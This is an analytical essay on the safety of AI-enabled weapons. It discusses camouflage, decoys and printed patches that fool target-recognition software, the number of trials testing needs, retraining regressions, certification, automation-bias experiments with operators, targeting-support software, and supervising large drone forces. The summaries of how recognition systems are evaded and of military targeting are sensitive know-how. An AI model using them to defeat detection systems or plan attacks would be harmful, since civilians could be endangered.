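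### Camouflage, decoys and disguise

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its score for both locating and naming vehicles fell from 86.6 out of 100 on ordinary vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones, although most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible. The camouflage hid the details that distinguish one type from another. The test included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, and a weapon that confused those two could attack its own side.

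Russian forces have painted trucks in zebra stripes, apparently because such trucks are unlikely to appear in training images, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). If the stripes only keep a drone from noticing a truck, they make the drone less effective but no less safe. Decoys are more of a safety problem because they attract attacks. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* describes decoy tanks in Ukraine that range from canvas over wooden frames to inflatable models that imitate a tank's heat and radar signature. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that a decoy need not be perfect, partly because the enemy has limited processing power. A missile strike on a decoy could kill a family if the decoy is beside a farmhouse, whereas in an empty field it would only waste money.

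Older weapons could be deceived too, as chaff deceived the *Jarrett*'s gun, but engineers could work out which false signals would match a written rule. With learned software, they have to find the weaknesses by experiment, and the results are not always alarming. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) used digital images to test 420 configurations of patches that an attacker could print and put on a drone boat's hull to fool a port's cameras. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 percent of attempts, but none made the software label it harmless.

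An ordinary disguise is harder to counter. Houthi forces have attacked ships with fishing boats carrying dummies as crew, and a camera system that labels such a boat a fishing vessel is correct about its appearance. Reifschneider therefore compares the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar. A check on closing speed flagged supposed recreational boats 94 to 95 percent of the time when they headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. An attacker can avoid this by approaching slowly, but that takes about 31 minutes from six nautical miles away, giving defenders time to investigate. These results come from recorded ship tracks with simulated attacks added, so a real radar might do worse.

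Using a second sensor that the same trick cannot fool is probably the best substitute for a readable library, but it does not make automatic fire safe. Reifschneider's combined checks wrongly flagged 12.3 percent of recreational boats. If 100 such boats approached a port in a day, about 12 would set off an alarm. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm sends out a patrol boat, but not if it fires a gun.

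### Vehicles and people

A tank's shape is good evidence that it is a military object, but a person's appearance is much weaker evidence of whether they may lawfully be attacked. Under the law of war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters, but may attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A person's legal protection can therefore change within seconds, with little or no change in how they look from a drone.

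This also makes testing harder. To test tank recognition, engineers need pictures and a reliable record of which ones contain tanks. But a picture of a person may not show whether he is a fighter. A man with a rifle beside a road could be one, or he could be a farmer guarding his animals, and careful reviewers might disagree. Software trained on their labels would learn their mistakes, including the kind American soldiers made in Kunar when they mistook children with sickles for armed men.

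Trucks fall somewhere between tanks and people in how easily they can be identified as military, since armies and businesses often use the same trucks. Some tests don't check whether software can make this distinction. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) counted tanks and civilian cars as a single class, "vehicle", so a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell them apart. Even on this easier task, the best model scored only about 30 out of 100 on military footage it had not been trained on.

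The closest replacement for the old library is to restrict automatic target selection to objects with a distinctive military shape and leave attacks on people to human judgment. Civilians standing near a tank would still be in danger, because the software may detect them correctly but be unable to judge whether the attack is worth the harm to them.

### Where better recognition could prevent mistakes

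People make many identification mistakes too, so better software could save lives. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* calls misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements and argues that more accurate recognition could reduce it. Recognition software appears to be improving in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which drones recognize targets has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat. It adds that the software reduces the load on tired or stressed operators and counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye.

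That last claim and the results on camouflaged vehicles can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because software may recognize a kind of camouflage that was in its training images and fail on one that was not. CSIS itself notes that the models need a continuous supply of new battlefield data.

The safest use of this ability may be software that can block an attack but not start one. Suppose people order 1,000 attacks and choose a civilian vehicle by mistake in 20 of them. If the software recognizes 16 of those vehicles and blocks the attacks, four mistaken attacks remain. If it also wrongly blocks 5 percent of the other 980, the military loses 49 legitimate attacks. Some of these blocks could endanger soldiers who needed the support, so a commander might insist on being able to override the software. The software would also catch fewer mistakes if the same poor image misled both it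 and the operator.

### Limits on area and time

Limits on where and how long older weapons could search relied on the area containing few harmless objects and on others having little time to arrive, not on the weapon recognizing targets well. A drone with only 30 minutes of fuel cannot attack anything after that, however bad its software is. An area limit is slightly less dependable because the drone must know its position, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals.

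As in the LOCAAS example, the table assumes that the software mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles it examines for targets.

| Search area (square miles) | Civilian vehicles per square mile | Vehicles examined | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 20 |

Cutting the search area by 90 percent cuts false matches by 90 percent, even if the software doesn't improve. But in a town, the same small area contains so many vehicles that a weapon would probably attack the wrong one before it found a real target. No practical limit on area would compensate for a 1 percent error rate there. The military would instead need to make recognition much better, have a person confirm each target, or not use the weapon in towns.

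Having one warhead limits a munition to one mistaken attack, an important limit that a large group of drones removes. Suppose ten drones search the same area, and each has a 10 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. On average, there will be one mistaken attack. If the drones' errors are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten will attack by mistake. But if they all run the same software, they could all mistake an unusual local truck for a missile launcher, and the chance of ten mistaken attacks could be 10 percent. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that relying on one "best" model creates a single point of failure and recommended using diverse models.

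Each drone in such a group could stay within its own approved limits while the group became far more dangerous. Commanders would also need a limit on the total number of attacks in an area, and a rule that pauses the whole group if one drone attacks something unexpected. Pausing the group requires working communications, which jamming may prevent, so commanders should be able to enforce the limit on total attacks by launching fewer drones.

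### How many clean trials are enough

Testing an older weapon gave useful evidence if the test conditions resembled combat and the weapon did not change afterward. Learned software makes both harder to ensure.

The formula for a clean combat record also gives the number of trials a test needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 1,000 times, testers need *n* independent trials without a mistake, where

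n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is roughly three divided by the failure rate. The table shows how many more trials they need if the software fails during the test, or if officials want a rate as low as one in 20,500, the rate at which Patriot shot down friendly flights in 2003.

| Mistakes during the test | Trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to support a rate below 1 in 20,500 |
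|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | About 61,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 | About 97,000 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | About 129,000 |

Testing image software on 3,000 pictures may amount to fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Liezenga and colleagues tested their models on 3,316 frames from 80 videos. Frames from one video usually show the same vehicles in the same light, so software that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. In the extreme case, the software gets either all of a video's frames right or all of them wrong, and the test amounts to only 80 trials. Eighty trials without a failure could not support a claim that the failure rate is below 3.7 percent.

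The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2,700 of the 3,000 trials took place in open country and 300 in towns, all without a mistake, the software could still fail in towns once in 100 times. Testers would need about 12,000 trials to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 separately for desert, forest, farmland and towns. Snow, darkness and camouflage would add more combinations than anyone could test.

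Testers therefore have to choose the conditions most likely to cause failures. Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up with software that groups test images by their surroundings and describes what each group has in common, so engineers can see where errors cluster. The software detected snow and other defects that they had added to pictures of dogs. In pictures of military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method is ready to replace human inspection.

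### Testing again after retraining

When engineers change one rule in an ordinary program, they can often work out which functions the change affects. Retraining can alter the numbers throughout a classifier, so a change meant to improve its performance on camouflaged tanks might affect how it labels buses. The 3,000 clean trials tested the old version. The new one will probably behave similarly on most images, but engineers can't assume it has the same error rate.

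Recent experiments show why a better overall score is not enough. Stein and colleagues retrained their detector on pictures in which an image generator had added camouflage. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and its score on ordinary vehicles did not fall. Its score on multispectral camouflage, which is also meant to hide a vehicle from heat sensors, fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though that drop could be chance, since scores varied by several points between training runs. When the researchers also trained the image generator on real examples of camouflage and doubled the share of generated pictures to 50 percent, the multispectral score reached 79.8, but the score across all camouflaged vehicles was only 64.9. Liezenga and colleagues found that training on civilian drone footage made detectors better at recognizing objects from the air but worse at recognizing them from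 the ground.

A regression test checks for such losses by running the new version on the cases the old version handled correctly. Engineers should compare the results case by case, because the new version could fix ten errors and introduce ten others without changing the total. They also need some test cases that nobody has used for training or tuning. Otherwise the software may improve on the test without improving in the field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly tuning it to do well there could make it less reliable in the tropics, even though its original training covered them.

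Simulation can supply many more trials, including ones too dangerous to stage, but its results are reliable only if the simulated sensors and scenery are realistic. Engineers can check this by simulating some field trials they have already run. If the simulator predicts the errors that occurred, they can place some trust in its results for similar conditions, but much less in its results for a kind of deception that nobody programmed into it.

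A program could combine these methods by releasing each new version in stages:

1. **Replay.** Run the new version on the regression tests and on fresh cases that its developers have not seen.
2. **Fly without weapons.** Put it on unarmed drones and record what it would have attacked. Twenty drones that each observed 50 separate vehicles a day would collect 1,000 cases daily, though people would still have to establish what each vehicle really was.
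3. **Require confirmation.** Arm the weapon, but let it attack only targets that an operator has confirmed.
4. **Widen its use.** Permit automatic selection only in the kinds of places where the earlier stages produced enough evidence.

Staging would specify the safety checks that Directive 3000.09 requires after software changes, but it would take time. The January 2026 strategy calls for updating software faster than an enemy can adapt, and running 3,000 new trials would take too long against an enemy who changes camouflage every month. A reasonable compromise would be to release an urgent update quickly for attacks that an operator confirms, and withhold automatic target selection until there is enough test evidence to support it.

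### Certification before a contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require certification before the department awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A "model card" would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions under which testers had validated the system, the system's known failures, and the uses it was not certified for.

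This would have helped with Maven, since users would have seen on the card that most of the images were Afghan before they relied on the software in Ukraine. It would also help with the Air Force's complaint to GAO that companies reveal too little about their models. And it would cover semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive exempts from senior review, and software that recommends targets, which the directive may not treat as a weapon.

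The timing is harder to defend. A small company may need a development contract to get access to military vehicles, classified images or a test range, so a strict rule could favor large firms that already have the data. It would be more practical to require an honest card before the contract and full certification before fielding. The card would also need to identify the exact version it describes and lapse after retraining until testers had checked the new one. Officials would also need better standards for certification. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that current procedures come from conventional systems and offer little guidance on how to measure AI.

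Experience with self-driving cars supports real-world testing before certification. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, examined self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In about half, the car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist, and the vehicle behind hit it. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had not anticipated either type of crash before the cars were on public roads. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, concludes that simulation alone could leave similar faults in weapons undiscovered and calls for physical test ranges.

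Her crash figures show which failures were common among crashes but not how often the cars crashed, so they cannot show that the cars were less safe than human drivers. Her evidence that language models reason poorly about space comes partly from tests of GPT-4, which are weak evidence about the models available in 2026. The argument for physical testing does not depend on either point. If anything, it is stronger for weapons than for cars, because an enemy will try to make weapons fail. But a car company can learn from millions of ordinary trips, while a military may get few realistic trials of a weapon before a war, so it has good reason to fly unarmed versions during exercises.

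### Safety terms and acceptable risk

Certification could also become a formality if developers choose what its terms mean. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organizations of using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the rigor they have in safety engineering. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company has not made a safety case if it reports only that it tried to make its model misbehave and found nothing serious. It would need to say which hazard it tested for, under what conditions, how many times, and what failure rate would be acceptable.

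The paper is mainly about large general-purpose models, so its criticism does not automatically apply to the recognition software in a munition. A company that can show 3,000 independent trials in the places where the military will use its weapon follows much the same logic as older safety engineering. The criticism applies much better to a language model that helps plan attacks, because the model's uses are so varied that it is hard to define a trial.

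Khlaaf and Myers West also object to using average human performance as the standard, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their warning is sound, because software that makes fewer mistakes on average could still attack every vehicle of one harmless type. But a commander choosing between a tired operator and a machine needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Officials should require both a comparison with people and an absolute limit on the failure rate.

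Their most useful point is that engineers can estimate a risk but should not decide whether the public must accept it. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed numerical limits on the risk of death from nuclear power, and argue that elected representatives and regulators should help set such limits. The Pentagon's directive sets no such limit for autonomous weapons. Testers can calculate how many trials would support a failure rate below one in 1,000, but not whether that rate is low enough. For Patriot in 2003, one mistake in every 1,000 friendly flights would have meant about 41 attacks on friendly aircraft in a month.

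## Whether supervision, training and review work at larger scale

Testing cannot rule out every mistake by learned software, so the military also relies on people to stop a faulty weapon, find out what went wrong and keep it from happening again. These safeguards developed around crewed ships and missile batteries, where the services could train each crew for months and investigate accidents one at a time. All of these safeguards would be harder to maintain with thousands of cheap drones.

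| Safeguard | Time | Information | Staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who can stop the weapon | Enough to notice a mistake and act | A view of the target besides the software's label; a working link | Few weapons per operator | Freedom to overrule the software |
| Certified crew | Regular practice, including with faulty equipment | The weapon's known errors | Experienced instructors | Examiners who are not responsible for meeting the deployment date |
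| Safety review | Enough to examine each version before release | Training data, test results, past accidents | Software and weapons specialists | Reviewers from outside the program |
| Accident investigation | Short enough to act before the fault recurs | Records of what the weapon detected and did | Investigators and analysts | Freedom to blame designers and senior commanders |
| Authority to withdraw the weapon | Hours or days | Prompt reports from every unit | Someone who can reach every unit | An official whose success does not depend on how many weapons are in use |

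### How much a weapon can do before anyone intervenes

A failing weapon's damage potential is the harm it can do before a person corrects it, and it grows when nobody has to approve each attack. To show this, Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same seeker and software to attack enemy radars, and supposes that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets.

| Weapon | Who chooses each target | Time in the air | Possible wrong attacks before a person can intervene |
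|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Person | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | Weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each munition already launched |
| Hypothetical drone that asks for approval | Person | Hours | One |
| Hypothetical autonomous drone | Weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

An operator who approves each attack may not prevent the first mistake, but can refuse to approve further attacks. Scharre therefore describes the operator as a fail-safe that limits the damage.

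Scharre also asks militaries to add up the possible damage from every weapon of the same type, because identical software has identical faults. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down. People make mistakes too, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one. He slightly understates the risk of shared human error, since Patriot crews had all learned to trust the system. Still, two crews can disagree about a target, which two copies of the same program cannot do.

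A hypothetical example shows what a shared fault could do. Suppose the military has 1,000 reusable armed drones and uses each one once a day. A fault in their software causes one wrong engagement in every 500 uses, so there are on average

1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 wrong engagements a day.

The mistakes continue until somebody finds the fault and the military withdraws all the drones. Testers could easily have missed the fault, because a test with 300 trials would have a 55 percent chance of showing no mistakes.

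Now suppose one ship's defensive gun has the same error rate and also fires once a day, far more often than a real one would. In both cases, officials recognize the fault after three wrong engagements and need ten more days to withdraw the weapon.

| | 1,000 drones | One ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until three wrong engagements | 1.5 days | 1,500 days |
| Further wrong engagements during the ten-day withdrawal | 20 | 0.02 |
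| Total | 23 | About 3 |

Officials discover the fault much sooner in the larger force, but almost all the additional harm comes in the ten days after they recognize it, so quick withdrawal matters far more for the drones than for the gun. The Army took 15 days to get corrected Patriot software to Dhahran in 1991. At two mistakes a day, the same delay would mean 30 wrong engagements.

The same average can also come from a much worse pattern. If the fault appears only in unusual conditions that occur on one day in 500, but then affects every drone, the military would see no mistakes for months and then 1,000 in a single day, which still averages two a day.

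### One operator and many weapons

Supervision becomes harder as each operator takes on more weapons. Suppose one person supervises 100 drones, and each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator would see ten possible targets a minute. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, the operator can check only two of them. Five operators could check ten a minute, but targets would arrive unevenly, so the operators would fall behind at busy moments.

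The operator's role determines what happens to the other eight attacks. If the drones need approval, those attacks wait, and the military may lose some real targets. If the drones attack unless the operator stops them, all eight go ahead unchecked. An overloaded operator is therefore much more dangerous when supervising than when approving each attack, although policy documents may describe both as human control.

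Scharre makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A steering wheel is useful to an attentive passenger in a slow car, but at highway speed in dense traffic it may give only "the illusion of control". Sometimes a person should not intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of a Navy F/A-18 taking off from a carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the computer sets the correct angle, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. But engineers know in great detail what a safe launch looks like, and a drone's search of a town is less predictable.

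Jamming can cut off supervision altogether, however many operators there are. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, proposes a fallback in *AI Safety* (2019), a plan written for the Navy. The commander would decide before launch whether the risk of unsupervised attacks is acceptable. If it isn't, a drone that loses its link would fly to a preset location or carry out a secondary mission. This protects bystanders but lets an enemy defeat the drones by jamming them, so commanders facing heavy jamming will be tempted to let the drones attack unsupervised.

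Lewis also urged the Navy to run experiments comparing operators who control one vehicle, several vehicles or a self-organizing swarm. These experiments would be more useful than a general rule about how many drones one person can supervise, because the right number depends on how often the drones find targets and how hard those targets are to identify.

### Experiments on people who receive advice from AI

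An operator with enough time may still accept a wrong recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

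The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people who had attended university and had taken part in an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn describe that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

Two other projects used simulated attacks. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, civilians decided whether to fire a drone's missile after a robot gave them random advice.

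| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time, the public about 18 percent |
| *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* | About 9,000 adults | People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time; this peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent for those with the most |
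| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Participants trusted the software less than human intelligence officers |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people at a university | When the robot disagreed, 58 percent of identifications changed and accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 423 people online | When the robot disagreed, 67 percent changed and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent |

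The tasks differed in an important way, which may explain why these results look contradictory. In the West Point rounds that produced the figures above, cadets could check the aircraft against a guide. Holbrook's participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each and had to remember whether a symbol had marked one of them as enemy or civilian. They had no way to check, and those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. A Patriot crew looking at a symbol for an incoming missile is in some ways closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

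The difference matters for the 1,000 drones. If operators had to approve every attack and accepted wrong advice 8 percent of the time, two wrong engagements a day would fall to about one every six days. If they accepted it 60 percent of the time, there would still be more than one a day. Neither rate would carry over exactly to a real operator, but the calculation shows that requiring human approval does not by itself guarantee a low rate of wrong engagements.

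The West Point result is encouraging, though training may not explain all of it. The public group got 52 percent of the practice questions right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77 percent. Some members of the public may not have been paying attention. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had much more experience with AI.

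Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, which they treat as evidence of aversion to algorithms. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer has not rejected any advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, so one would expect about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis covers 516, which is nearly all of them.

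The Israeli study, which Shereshevsky conducted with two colleagues, provides better evidence that military personnel can distrust software. He reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers. The difference was greatest when the strike would harm many civilians, and more detailed information removed it. His summary does not give the size of these differences. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly reports that people in realistic simulations did not necessarily take an AI tool's data into account.

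None of this settles how a trained crew would behave in combat. The participants were not in danger, had not been on watch for nine hours and had not spent weeks with a system that was nearly always right. The last difference could be especially important, because an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Advice that is wrong half the time may therefore make people unusually alert. The West Point experiment also tested only whether cadets followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they would notice a threat that the software had missed.

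The large survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. The survey did not assign people to learn about AI, so other differences between respondents could explain the pattern. Still, a short course that mostly demonstrates what the software can do might make operators worse supervisors. Certification should include drills in which the software reports high confidence in a wrong answer, since Hawley's Patriot research found that an inadequately trained crew leaves the machine in control.

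Operators also need accurate information about testing. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. A commander who hears that a weapon has passed "extensive testing" could be similarly misled if the tests took place somewhere very different from where the weapon will be used.

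### Software that recommends targets

Software can shape an attack without firing a weapon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System let the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps use 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". By then, Central Command was reportedly using Maven heavily against Iran.

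If a person makes that final decision, the software may not count as a weapon under Directive 3000.09, and the weapon that carries out the attack can be semi-autonomous. The senior review could then miss a serious source of error, because a missile's test record does not show whether software has mislabeled the building the missile will hit. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy research group IAPS, calls such software a neglected source of military AI risk.

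A larger number of targets could also leave less time to review each one. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers had spent eight hours reviewing each target under the human-led process, and their total working time stayed the same, they would have less than three minutes for each target the AI system found.

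Shereshevsky worries about faster targeting even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left targets alone partly because they could not find or attack them all. Faster targeting removes that practical limit. He suggests stricter rules for attacks that rely on targeting software, such as presuming an attack unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm or allowing attacks only on high-value targets. He acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and that a determined army might cause similar destruction without the software.

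His concern is compatible with his finding that personnel distrust AI. Officers who approve 90 percent of 100 targets a year authorize 90 attacks. If they become much more skeptical and approve only half of 18,250 targets a year, they still authorize more than 9,000.

Horowitz, who worries about senior commanders trusting such tools too much, told Schneider that the procedures, training and incentives that govern troops in the field do not necessarily apply to the people above them. For example, a general who uses software to plan a hundred strikes may have had no training in how it fails, even though an operator may need a certificate to launch one drone.

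### Incentives, urgency and review

Horowitz is much less worried about an unreliable American drone swarm. He thinks militaries are conservative about weapons, and that a person would have to activate the swarm and answer for what it did. Commanders and operators whose lives depend on a weapon also want it to work. Kahn adds that militaries can control how their members use AI through testing, doctrine and training, so they might manage its risks better than companies do.

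These incentives are strongest when a failure endangers the people using the weapon. An operator miles away may never learn that a drone hit a farmer's truck instead of a missile launcher. Even danger to friendly forces does not guarantee a repair. The Army knew Patriot had a classification fault but did not correct it before the 2003 war.

Schneider asked how much legal rules matter if leaders disregard them and no inspector general checks. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's compliance with the law, not a reason to object to autonomous weapons in particular. He is right about deliberate crimes, which people can commit with any weapon. But weak oversight also makes accidents harder to detect, and an undetected fault does more damage in a large force whose weapons all run the same software.

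Urgency leaves less time for review. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, Scharre agrees that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster. He blames delays more on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture than on ethics policies. But he expects that people will be unable to supervise everything AI does in a fast war, and writes that the Pentagon's methods for making sure AI is reliable "will need to catch up".

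Reviewing every software update would take more reviewers or much narrower reviews. In 1998 the Navy's safety board held about 55 formal reviews a year. If 20 weapons each received new software every month, there would be 240 versions a year to examine. The board could approve menu changes with little scrutiny and concentrate on changes to target recognition, but someone qualified would still have to decide which changes needed a closer look. Additional reviewers could come from outside the Responsible AI office, which had filled only three of its ten jobs when GAO checked.

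There is little evidence of how the senior policy review handles even a small workload. As of December 2021, nobody had put forward a weapon that required it, according to *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a CNA study (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021). The study lists 565 questions about possible risks, which programs could turn into contract requirements and commanders could use as a checklist before an operation. A checklist would make reviews more consistent, but a hurried officer could tick the boxes without investigating the answers.

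### Learning from accidents and withdrawing a weapon

Lewis wants the Navy to design AI weapons around the causes of past accidents. In the friendly-fire cases he analyzed, someone in the force usually knew the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the person who fired. The same thing happened with the *Gettysburg* five years after he wrote. Reviewing each weapon by itself could miss this problem, because the information needed is often on another ship or aircraft.

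Lewis proposes several remedies that do not depend on better target recognition. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes shot civilians who approached checkpoints, so commanders arranged positions to give soldiers more time to judge a threat. Forces defending a port could similarly place sensors farther out, warn an approaching boat and try to disable it before using lethal force.

He also suggests accepting more risk to uncrewed vehicles. A drone can wait or move closer for a better look, since nobody aboard will die if it misjudges a threat. This is a safety advantage over a crewed ship. The 2023 directive partly gives up this advantage by exempting from senior review supervised automatic weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

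Lewis recommends regular experiments that combine exercises with simulation to find problems before a war. Analysts would measure how people and machines performed together instead of asking observers simply to approve or reject the result, and the measurements would inform training and tactics. He also wants the Navy to make a specific person responsible for AI safety. He cites special operations forces in Afghanistan, which examined their targeting after civilian casualties and then harmed civilians less often while succeeding in more missions. That case involved human decisions, so it supports his method of learning more directly than it supports any particular design for an autonomous weapon.

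Investigators need good records to do this. Stumborg and colleagues call for logs of a system's inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes. A reusable drone can return with its log, but a munition destroys its log when it explodes, and jamming may prevent it from sending a copy first. Some of the weapons that are hardest to supervise will therefore also leave the least evidence.

Inspecting attack sites could fill some of the gap. If the 1,000 hypothetical drones each made one attack a day and analysts inspected 100 of those attacks at random, they would find the first wrong attack after about five days on average, by which time about ten would have occurred. Inspecting every attack would reduce the average wait to half a day but require ten times as much work, and some sites would be in enemy territory.

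Once investigators suspect a shared fault, somebody must be able to stop every unit from using the weapon before the investigation is finished. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003 had this effect, and Iraq happened to fire no more missiles afterward. A commander who depended on 1,000 drones with the same software might still need them during a suspension, and would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence while the mistakes continued.

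Commanders can order a withdrawal more easily if the drones have a more restricted mode to fall back on. Lewis recommends matching the degree of autonomy to the threat and surroundings, so a commander could require approval for every attack while engineers looked for the fault. Drones with a working radio link could then stay in use. This restriction would not help with munitions like the Harpy that were already in the air, because an operator may be unable to recall them and they can keep searching for more than two hours after the order to stop.
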